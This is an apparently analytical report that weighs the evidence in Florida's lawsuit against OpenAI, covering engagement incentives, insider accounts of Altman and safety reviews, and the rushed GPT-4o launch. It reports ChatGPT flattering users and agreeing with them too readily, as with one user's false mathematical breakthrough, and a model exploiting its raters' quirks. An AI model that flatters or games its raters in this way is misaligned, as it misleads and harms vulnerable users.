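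There is little doubt that at least some 2025 versions of ChatGPT agreed with users too readily. OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that an update that year had made the model "too agreeable". Florida also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret because "yes" is often the correct answer. The state also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who examined Allan Brooks's chats with ChatGPT. The chatbot had convinced Brooks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. By Adler's count, it expressed agreement in 86% of the exchanges and flattery in 91%. This is better evidence because Brooks was wrong, but it covers only one user.

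The best evidence for the second step comes from outside the complaint. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when OpenAI tested several versions of GPT-4o on some users in spring 2025, people were more likely to return daily to the version that later proved excessively flattering. The versions also differed in other ways, so flattery may explain only part of the result. Flattery can also put people off. Many users complained as soon as OpenAI released that version to everyone.

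ChatGPT's overall growth doesn't settle the question. In August 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it was on track for 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-4o was the default model during those months. OpenAI replaced it that August with the less flattering GPT-5, and by the autumn Altman was reporting more than 800 million, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Flattery may have helped ChatGPT grow, but ChatGPT could evidently grow with less of it.

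The state is right that longer conversations produce more training data, because ChatGPT's default setting lets OpenAI train on what people type. But the state offers no evidence of what the extra data is worth. Some of it may do harm, since OpenAI traced the April 2025 failure to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

OpenAI wrote that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". It therefore agrees with Florida that people who keep coming back are more likely to pay, but disputes what brings them back. Florida cites Brooks, who bought a subscription when ChatGPT told him he needed one to develop his theory. The state has no figures on how often this happens.

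Longer conversations also don't necessarily make OpenAI more money. The company pays for the computing behind every reply, so a subscriber on a fixed plan who talks for six hours costs it more than one who talks for ten minutes. The longer conversation pays off only if it leads to an upgrade, stops the person from cancelling, or produces valuable enough data. Advertising would give OpenAI a more direct reason to prolong conversations, but the company was still working on it in December 2025.

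Florida's allegation of deliberate design is the weakest part of its argument. The complaint says "This is purposeful" about ChatGPT's tendency to prolong conversations, but cites no OpenAI document or employee to support the claim. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model can exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers. If ChatGPT's flattery arose that way, OpenAI may have profited from it without planning it. Florida would then do better to ask how long the company kept a profitable flaw after noticing it.

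### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI came to pay close attention to how much people used its products. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was "controversial at the time", because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

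In August 2025 OpenAI said that instead of judging success by time spent or clicks, it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," it wrote. But it said it also paid attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

These statements are consistent with what employees told the *Times*. Florida alleges that OpenAI wants longer conversations, but this evidence is about more frequent visits. A person who asks for one recipe each evening and a person who talks to ChatGPT all night both count as one daily user, so OpenAI can pursue daily users without trying to lengthen conversations.

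The same fact is also a reason for concern, because someone who has become dependent on ChatGPT counts as a daily user just like someone who finds it useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said in a *New York Times* article excerpted by Longreads (2025) that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user." In spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it had detailed figures on whether people came back but much poorer information on what was happening to them.

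A study by OpenAI and MIT researchers, published in March 2025, found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting users to take a break during very long sessions, which would have discouraged heavy use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months. It introduced the reminders in August.

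Florida could present this as OpenAI putting usage before safety, and the researchers' hesitation suggests that they expected resistance. But three employees said the delay happened because some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed. Nobody is reported to have rejected the reminders because they would reduce use.

### The "Code Orange" memo

The clearest evidence of a growth target dates from October 2025. Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's internal messages. He said the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Gizmodo and other outlets have repeated these details, which all appear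 to come from the *Times* investigation.

This is much better evidence than a diary entry from 2017 because it concerns ChatGPT itself, comes from the person in charge of the product, and shows that he knew a safer model could be less popular. Florida doesn't mention it in the complaint, although the *Times* published its report six months before the state sued.

Turley's October 2025 memo is limited evidence, though, because he could have meant to win users back with a faster or more capable chatbot. The *Times* did not report that he asked anyone to weaken a safeguard. OpenAI did relax some restrictions that month, letting users choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT and announcing erotic conversations for adults. Altman justified the changes by saying the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The timing fits Florida's theory, but it would also fit if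 OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem. The memo also came too late to explain the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, or anything OpenAI did before Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, took his life in April 2025.

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" after Google released a strong new model. He told staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, and to pause work on advertising and shopping agents, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges*. OpenAI was postponing a source of income to make its chatbot more competitive. This supports the claim that OpenAI puts growth first, but it supports the claim that OpenAI puts profit first only if "profit" means profit some years away. The label is also less dramatic than it sounds. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple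 Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the company had declared code reds before to get staff to focus on one thing.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI says it releases models early because that is how it learns to make them safe. This alternative explanation is stronger than Florida acknowledges.

A small trial can miss rare harms. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would include an average of 0.7 such people (1,000 × 0.0007). Even a carefully run trial of that size would have about a 50% chance of including none of them, since (1 − 0.0007)^1,000 ≈ 0.5.

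Waiting to release models can also be risky. A company that kept its models private for years and then released a far more powerful one would learn about misuse, dependence and failed safeguards when mistakes were more dangerous. Releasing weaker systems first lets the developer find and correct those problems while it can still withdraw a model. On this view, income from ChatGPT pays for the research, so growth and safety need not conflict.

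This is probably what Altman meant at the TED conference in April 2025, when he spoke of learning from deployment "while the stakes are relatively low". The Florida Attorney General's Office says he preferred this to "using safety guardrails", but that phrase is the state's. In the passage it quotes, Altman doesn't reject guardrails, and he says of safety that "you have to care about it all along this exponential curve". The word "relatively" suggests he was comparing current systems with the more powerful ones he expects to build later.

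Florida replies that the stakes were already high, and says Altman made the remark on the day Adam Raine died. The timing is not evidence of what Altman knew, but the objection doesn't depend on it. A risk can be low for the average user and extreme for a few, and with hundreds of millions of users, even a tiny share is a lot of people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

Iterative deployment justifies early release only if the company looks for harm and acts on what it finds. OpenAI did poorly at both in early 2025, when it wasn't looking for signs of distress among users and put off the break reminders for months. Testing could also reveal some of the danger before a public release. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested its technology before ChatGPT existed and found that it sometimes gave detailed, disturbing guidance on eating disorders and suicide.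 She told the *Times* that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

OpenAI did learn something from earlier releases. Specialists who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in longer conversations. Iterative deployment plausibly explains OpenAI's general policy, but it is a much weaker defence of releasing a product without watching for a danger that some of its staff had already identified.

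### From a motive to a decision

The financial evidence makes it believable that OpenAI would accept some risk to users to grow. The company needed investors' money, at least one of its leaders wanted to be a billionaire, and the head of ChatGPT set a target for daily users when a safer model proved less popular.

But OpenAI had these incentives even when it acted against them. It withdrew the flattering update within days, although people in its own trial had returned to that version more often, and it made GPT-5 less validating. The incentives alone therefore can't explain why the company made any one decision, careful or careless.

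Motives other than money would also have pushed OpenAI towards early releases. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email from May 2015, before OpenAI existed, in which Altman told Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A person who believed that might hurry even with no money to be made, and balance sheets can't show which motive prevailed.

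To prove that OpenAI made a safety decision for money, Florida needs evidence from the people who made it, such as a message in which a manager rejects a specific safeguard because it would reduce daily use. If OpenAI tested its safeguards on groups of users, as it did with new versions of GPT-4o, it may have records of how each safeguard affected the number of people who returned. Those records, and what managers wrote to each other after seeing them, would be much stronger evidence of motive than the company's valuation.

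## What board members and safety staff said

In parts VI and VII of its complaint, Florida quotes former directors, senior researchers and members of OpenAI's safety teams. Several accused Altman of lying or said the company put products ahead of safety, some under oath. But most were worried about Altman's honesty, or about much more powerful AI systems that OpenAI might build later. None of the insiders Florida names in those parts warned that ChatGPT would harm children or people in distress.

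### Where the accounts come from

Most of the accounts became public through the *New Yorker*'s April 2026 investigation or Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland that spring.

Farrow and Marantz's investigation drew on documents as well as interviews. Farrow wrote on X that they had reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos and obtained more than 200 pages of documents relating to a close colleague, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found many small episodes rather than a smoking gun. He said that together these episodes convinced people like Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that Altman was the wrong person to control such a powerful technology.

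Some of their sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether an unnamed person witnessed an event or had a grudge, which is common in this industry. A story that many people repeat may also have started with one rival. Farrow said that officials, investors and rivals had passed on damaging stories about Altman's private life, often as common knowledge, and that he found nothing to support them after months of checking.

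Witnesses in the Musk case testified under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could question them. But the trial didn't settle whether they were right. On 18 May 2026, the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal. The judge had said that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), but the jurors never had to decide that. Even a win for Musk would have established only that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

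The main accounts vary a lot in how directly they reached the public:

| Insider | Form of the account | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, senior researcher | Notes from the time, quoted in the press | Fundraising, and safety terms in the Microsoft deal |
| Mira Murati, chief technology officer | Sworn testimony | Altman's honesty, including about one safety review |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | Memos from 2023 and sworn testimony | Altman's honesty and management |
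| Helen Toner, director | Public interview and sworn testimony | Altman's candour with the board |
| Tasha McCauley, director | Sworn testimony | Dishonesty and weak oversight |
| Jan Leike, head of the superalignment team | Email quoted in the press and a signed public post | Products and revenue ranking above safety |
| Superalignment researchers | Anonymous press accounts | Too little computing power |
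| William Saunders, superalignment researcher | Press interviews under his own name | Release dates ranking above safety |
| Rosie Campbell, AGI readiness researcher | Sworn testimony | The closing of teams that studied future AI |

### Disputes before ChatGPT

In the earliest accounts, Page Hedley, a former ethics adviser at OpenAI, proposed ways for countries to cooperate and avoid an AI arms race. According to the *New Yorker* account that the Florida Attorney General's Office cites, Greg Brockman asked how this would help OpenAI raise money and suggested playing world powers off against each other, perhaps in a bidding war. OpenAI never carried out the idea. Farrow told WNYC Studios that the company described it as one of many it considered for a time.

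Dario Amodei's complaint is about Microsoft's $1 billion investment. The state alleges that he gave Altman a list of safety demands, including that OpenAI would help any project that achieved AGI, even a competitor's. It says Altman agreed, but the provision disappeared as the deal was closing, and Altman then denied that it had existed. The state cites no source in the paragraph that makes these allegations. It does cite the *New Yorker* for a remark Amodei wrote at the time, that everything was "a rotating set of schemes to raise money". Amodei left in 2020 and founded Anthropic, a rival, so he has an obvious interest in damaging OpenAI. He wrote the remark before he had that interest, so it is better evidence than anything he might say now. But OpenAI had no public chatbot at the time, so the remark is not direct evidence about ChatGPT.

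### Two safety reviews

An internal OpenAI panel, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed new models before release. Florida's most specific claims about Altman and safety are that he misled colleagues about this process.

The earlier episode took place at a board meeting in December 2022. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing to release. The directors asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of those features. The state also says Altman failed to mention a product release that had gone ahead without completing a required review. That release was probably the deployment of GPT-4 in India, which TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes as one of the red flags that led the board to fire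 Altman.

If the account is right, Altman gave the directors false information about safety, knowingly or not. It is less clear whether users were exposed to an unsafe feature. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the panel had time after the meeting to approve the features that lacked approval. The state doesn't identify those features or say whether the panel ever approved them. The release without a full review is more serious because OpenAI's own process had failed by then. But the state doesn't say what the review would have covered or whether anyone was hurt.

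There is better evidence for the second episode, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. In a video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth, she answered "no", a reply also reported in Futurism's *Under Oath*. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. His written reply, which Florida quotes from the *New Yorker*, was "ugh … confused where sam got that impression."

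Murati described the conversation under oath from first-hand knowledge, and a message from the time supports her account. Florida filed its complaint almost four weeks after jurors watched her deposition, yet the complaint cites only the magazine. Florida also seems to have confused the people involved. The complaint says Altman made the claim to "the OpenAI president", who was Brockman, but Murati testified that Altman made it to her.

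Murati's answer and Kwon's message don't prove that Altman lied. Murati could tell from Kwon that the statement was false, but not whether Altman believed it, and Kwon's confusion could also have come from a misunderstanding between him and Altman. They also don't show that GPT-4 Turbo skipped review. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever, who had described the episode in his memos to the board, whether the model had gone through the safety board. Sutskever said he didn't know, and that he also didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review.

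Musk's lawyer went further in court, arguing that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Local News Matters reported. But the lawyer had asked Schizer to assume the facts on which he based that opinion.

The safety review may not have been very demanding. According to Lopatto (2026), Helen Toner compared building AI models to alchemy in her deposition and said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A dangerous model could therefore have passed review.

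### Sutskever's memos

In autumn 2023, Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page document that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman, and he sent the document by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he confirmed the accusations at trial and said he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year.

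The memos show what Sutskever, one of OpenAI's most senior scientists, believed before anyone had sued, but they are weaker evidence of what Altman did. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots had come from Murati. The memos also included a claim that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he didn't check with Lightcap. He didn't speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo either. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but denied learning any facts that changed his view of that episode.

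Florida says the memos described how Altman deceived people about "internal safety protocols". The GPT-4 Turbo section fits that description, but most of the episodes Sutskever discussed in the deposition were about running the company. For example, he accused Altman of telling him and another researcher conflicting things about how it would be run. Murati similarly testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and would tell one person the opposite of what he had told another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She said her criticism was "completely management related".

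Both witnesses had mixed interests. Sutskever runs a competing AI company, but he is harder to dismiss as a hostile rival because he still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

### The firing and return of Altman

The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Florida quotes it as saying he was "not candid in his communications with the board". According to Marantz, the board's phrase was "not consistently candid", a milder accusation.

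Tasha McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018, explained the decision in a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026. According to Local News Matters, she said the directors were concerned about lies, Altman's resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. She said other people were copying the dishonesty. She also doubted that the nonprofit's board still had meaningful control over the for-profit business when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

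Toner had given her own explanation in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and "in some cases" lied outright to the board. The two directors give consistent accounts, but they worked together on the decision to fire him and would naturally want to defend it.

On 20 November, Microsoft hired Altman to lead a new AI project, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him. They signed a letter telling the board that it had undermined the company's mission. Murati's signature came first. Sutskever changed sides too. The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes his explanation that if Altman didn't return, "OpenAI would be destroyed". OpenAI reinstated Altman on 21 November and replaced most of its board.

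Many of the staff who revolted had shares that would have lost value if the company collapsed, so their revolt doesn't show that they thought Altman was honest. But OpenAI could use the directors' handling of the firing in cross-examination. Sutskever, who had voted for it, called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He recalled that Toner had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, and that the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI could cite this to portray the directors as people with strong views about the dangers of AI who wanted a different company in charge. Farrow, who took the accusations against Altman seriously, also thought the old board had handled the firing badly.

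Altman has given different answers to the charge of dishonesty. When the board pressed him about it, he reportedly said, "I can't change my personality." One director took this to mean he would keep lying, but it could also be a clumsy admission that he tells people what they want to hear. In his interviews with Farrow, he acknowledged some problems of this kind, described himself as a people-pleaser and said he had changed over time. In court, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he also denied that OpenAI had tried to steal a charity, though that charge has little to do with what he told the directors about safety.

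### An inquiry with no written report

The departing directors made an independent investigation a condition of leaving. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. People close to the inquiry told the *New Yorker* that its design limited transparency and that nobody wrote a report. According to the magazine, Altman said he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter called that "an absolute, outright lie".

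In March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of the investigation. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and said concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. This is the company's best answer to Florida's use of the episode. But OpenAI wrote the summary itself, and outsiders can't check it against the investigators' findings without the full report. Separating trust from safety also fits poorly with Toner's and McCauley's accounts, because a board that can't trust its chief executive can't rely on what he says about safety.

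Florida's job is harder because there is no report for it to demand, and OpenAI would probably argue that legal privilege protects the lawyers' notes. The state could still question Taylor, Summers and the former directors about what they told investigators or heard from them.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's superalignment team worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Florida says that Altman promised the team 20% of OpenAI's computing power but that it got 1% to 2%. The 1% to 2% figure comes from the *New Yorker*. A researcher on the team told the magazine that most of the team's computing power was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips", and the researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money.

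The comparison is less straightforward than the state suggests. The state dates the pledge to 2022, but OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The 1% to 2% appears to be a share of all the computing power OpenAI had while the team existed, which may have been a much larger amount.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. It would then have promised the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the whole company used 250 units in the first year, the team's 5 would be 2% of the total, and OpenAI would be keeping its promise. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the real figures, so it is hard to say whether it had fallen behind.

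The researchers could still have had good reason to complain. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, so the team could not have received four years of computing. Whether OpenAI kept the promise in some other form depends on how much computing it gave to similar research elsewhere in the company. The remark about old chips also suggests the team had low priority, whatever share of computing it received. But the researchers were guessing when they said money was the reason. A company might also give its best chips to its largest training runs because it wants to reach AGI first.

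### The departures of 2024

Jan Leike resigned as head of the superalignment team in May 2024. On 17 May he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He had been blunter in an email to the board, which Florida quotes from the *New Yorker*: "We are prioritizing the product and revenue above all else." He listed AI capabilities and research as the company's second priority, and alignment and safety as its third. Altman agreed on X that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

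Leike's public post is easier to verify than his email, but the email is more useful to Florida because he mentions revenue in it. The state gives no date for the email. If Leike sent it before the board fired Altman, it would show that the head of a safety team had already warned the directors about the company's priorities.

Leike and Sutskever are the two senior researchers who, according to Florida, left because of the rushed review of GPT-4o. Sutskever gave a different reason in his deposition, saying he "had a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company. He might have had other reasons that he didn't want to discuss, but Florida can't use his testimony to prove the one it alleges.

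William Saunders, a former member of Leike's team, said in July 2024 that OpenAI was prioritising "newer, shinier products" and that people had done work "in service of meeting the shipping date". He had also compared OpenAI to the builders of the *Titanic*. He gave these interviews under his own name, and the conflict he described between release dates and safety is close to Florida's theory. But in the remarks the state quotes, he doesn't mention a decision by Altman or a harm to users that more time would have prevented.

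A month earlier, Saunders and other current and former AI company employees had published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and asked the companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. The risks they listed ranged from inequality and misinformation to human extinction. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important. The letter shows that experienced insiders thought money was distorting the companies' behaviour, but it was about the whole industry, so Florida can't use it to prove that OpenAI made a particular decision.

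OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness Team later in 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there, Local News Matters reported. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than the ones they replaced. OpenAI offered her team a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she didn't see one that would let her continue her work.

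Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial AI products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. That comparison hurt Musk's case but would do little to rebut Florida's allegation, because a company can be more careful than xAI and still be negligent. TechCrunch also noted that OpenAI publishes model evaluations and a safety framework, but the company declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI.

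### Did anyone warn about ordinary users?

In his case against OpenAI, Musk cited lawsuits linking ChatGPT to self-harm and said that his own chatbot, Grok, had a cleaner record, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI In Court To Check ChatGPT's Safety*. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and competes with it, so his claims don't show what its staff knew about the chatbot. Gretchen Krueger, the former policy researcher who told the *Times* that harm to users "was foreseen", would be a much better witness, but the state doesn't quote her in its account of what OpenAI knew.

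The evidence about safety reviews is the most relevant to the danger Florida is suing over, because the panel examined models before their public release. If Altman wrongly told Murati that a model could skip this review, Florida's claim that he later overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o is more plausible. The argument would be stronger if the panel had been checking how models respond to teenagers or suicidal people, but neither the state nor reporters covering the trial have said that it was.

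It is harder to draw conclusions from OpenAI's treatment of the superalignment team. Florida can argue that if OpenAI neglected a danger it had called a threat to humanity, it was unlikely to take smaller dangers seriously. But even a company that cared only about money could underfund research on controlling future AI, which brings in no customers, and still spend heavily on protecting users, because a chatbot that encourages suicide can drive customers away and lead to lawsuits. Determining whether OpenAI did so would require evidence about its product teams, and most of these witnesses weren't on them.

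Leike's email is harder for OpenAI to explain away. In the passage Florida quotes, he says the company ranked safety as a whole below revenue, and he doesn't limit the point to future systems. Among the insider accounts in the complaint, it is probably the best evidence that growth took priority. But he led a team competing for resources, and he gave his judgement of the company's priorities without naming a safeguard it had rejected.

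Toner and McCauley can't say much about the decisions that matter most to Florida's case, because they left the board in November 2023, about six months before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Their testimony could help show that the board couldn't supervise Altman properly in 2023, but other directors were in place by the time of the launch.

Florida may also have trouble using Altman's reputation at trial. Courts generally don't let a party argue that a person probably lied on one occasion because he had lied on others. They are more willing to hear about earlier conduct that shows what someone knew or intended. If Altman testifies, the state can also challenge his credibility. Murati's account has the best chance of being useful because it concerns what Altman said about the need for a safety review. To connect it to the deaths in the complaint, Florida would have to show that he did something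 similar when OpenAI was preparing GPT-4o.

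## The GPT-4o launch of May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch is Florida's most specific example of OpenAI putting a release ahead of safety. In paragraphs 163 to 165 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office describes four steps:

1. In early 2024, OpenAI learned that Google planned to release an updated AI model that spring.
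2. OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to the day before Google's.
3. It tested the model for one week, when the job required months.
4. Safety staff demanded more time, and Altman personally overruled them.

Insiders have told reporters that OpenAI hurried the final tests because of Google. The fourth step is much less certain, because in the most detailed press account a different executive refused the extra time. More of the same tests also probably would not have protected distressed users, since those tests were about catastrophes such as bioweapon attacks.

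### Tracing the four steps

Florida's only footnote in those three paragraphs cites Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* for an insider's remark that people planned the launch after-party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Futurism took the remark from a July 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, which the Sun Journal reprinted. The *Post* relied on three people familiar with the matter and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests new models for catastrophic risks. All of them spoke anonymously.

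That October, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) published a fuller account of the launch in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, based on interviews with current and former employees and others who knew the company. Those sources were anonymous too.

The remaining source is a lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025, alleging that the company knowingly put profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). Florida's account closely follows the family's *First Amended Complaint* (Raine, 2025). Both contain the words "Altman personally overruled them", and Florida's paragraph about the preparedness team matches one of the Raines' almost word for word. Florida doesn't cite the Raine suit for either passage.

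Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), dated ten days after Florida's, repeats the claims about the overruling and the single week. Repeating an allegation across three lawsuits doesn't corroborate it without a witness or a document. Some evidence may come from the Raines, who expect to show that OpenAI's own safety team objected to GPT-4o's release, according to a press release from Tech Justice Law Project.

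| Claim | Public basis for it |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI knew what Google was planning | Anonymous insiders (Kahn and colleagues) |
| OpenAI chose 13 May to get ahead of Google | Anonymous insiders (Kahn and colleagues); OpenAI denies it |
| OpenAI had planned a later launch | Pleading alone |
| The tests took about a week | Anonymous insiders and an anonymous OpenAI representative (Sun Journal) |
| The tests should have taken months | Pleading alone |
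| Safety staff asked for more time | An anonymous insider (Kahn and colleagues) |
| Altman overruled them | Pleading alone |

### The choice of date

According to Kahn and colleagues' sources, OpenAI knew that Google would present new AI features and preview a powerful model at its conference on 14 May, and scheduled its own event for the day before to steal attention from Google. OpenAI denies this and says that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. Its denial is hard to reconcile with the preparedness representative's account that testers had to fit their work around the launch date.

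Florida goes further and says OpenAI moved the launch forward. The Raines say the company had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. Neither gives a source, and Kahn and colleagues don't mention an earlier plan. The difference matters because companies often time announcements to upstage a rival, but bringing a launch forward by months could mean giving up time set aside for testing. An internal schedule from early 2024, which Florida can ask for, would probably show whether OpenAI changed the date.

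### A week of final tests

The preparedness team's representative told the *Post* that the tests took a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing was "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it". Florida quotes both criticisms but omits his view that a week was enough. Florida also says employees were dismayed to see their "vaunted new preparedness protocol" become an afterthought. The reporters wrote that phrase, and in the same sentence they wrote that employees expected GPT-4o to pass.

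The representative said he spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, in April about how tight the timing would be. He said they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. To prepare, he said, the team did practice runs and lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

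The fallback plan makes the party seem less reckless, since OpenAI had something else to launch if the newest version failed. But the plan depended on people spotting a problem quickly, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews the results, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

One of Kahn and colleagues' sources gave a harsher account, saying staff had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. GPT-4o came out before the tests were entirely finished or checked, though the safety team's preliminary view was that it was safe to launch. A safety researcher later told colleagues that the model might be a "high" risk for persuasion, a rating that would have barred its release under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI attributed the higher rating to a flaw in the later tests. If the researcher was right, this is the clearest example of haste affecting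 the outcome, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published those tests.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the *Post* that the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch "was stressful for our teams". Held also said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

GPT-4o received more safety testing than the "one-week evaluation" Florida cites. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and how the company tested for them, says outside testers began work in early March, about ten weeks before the launch. It also says OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk tests throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch". The one-week evaluation was probably that final sweep.

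Florida doesn't identify who required "months of testing" either. The Raines, citing "reports", write that OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation", but neither press investigation gives the length of the original plan.

### Who refused the extra time?

Florida needs the fourth step to tie Altman personally to the launch. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* noted that the Raine suit also focuses extensively on his actions. But according to Kahn and colleagues' source, the safety teams pleaded with Murati, who had sometimes delayed launches for them over the objections of commercial teams. This time she said the date couldn't change.

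Murati may have been passing on a decision that Altman had already made. The *Post* attributed the May date to "OpenAI's leaders" without saying which ones. If Altman set the date and knew that staff wanted more time, Florida's allegation would be roughly right even if he never spoke to them.

Florida may also have confused two launches. Kahn and colleagues describe Altman pushing out a model over staff objections, but that model was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Their source said he was eager to impress investors. The account would help Florida show a pattern, though it comes from one anonymous person and concerns a different product.

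Murati is the obvious person to ask who decided that the GPT-4o launch date could not move. She would know, and she has already testified under oath about what Altman told her about GPT-4 Turbo.

### What OpenAI's rules required

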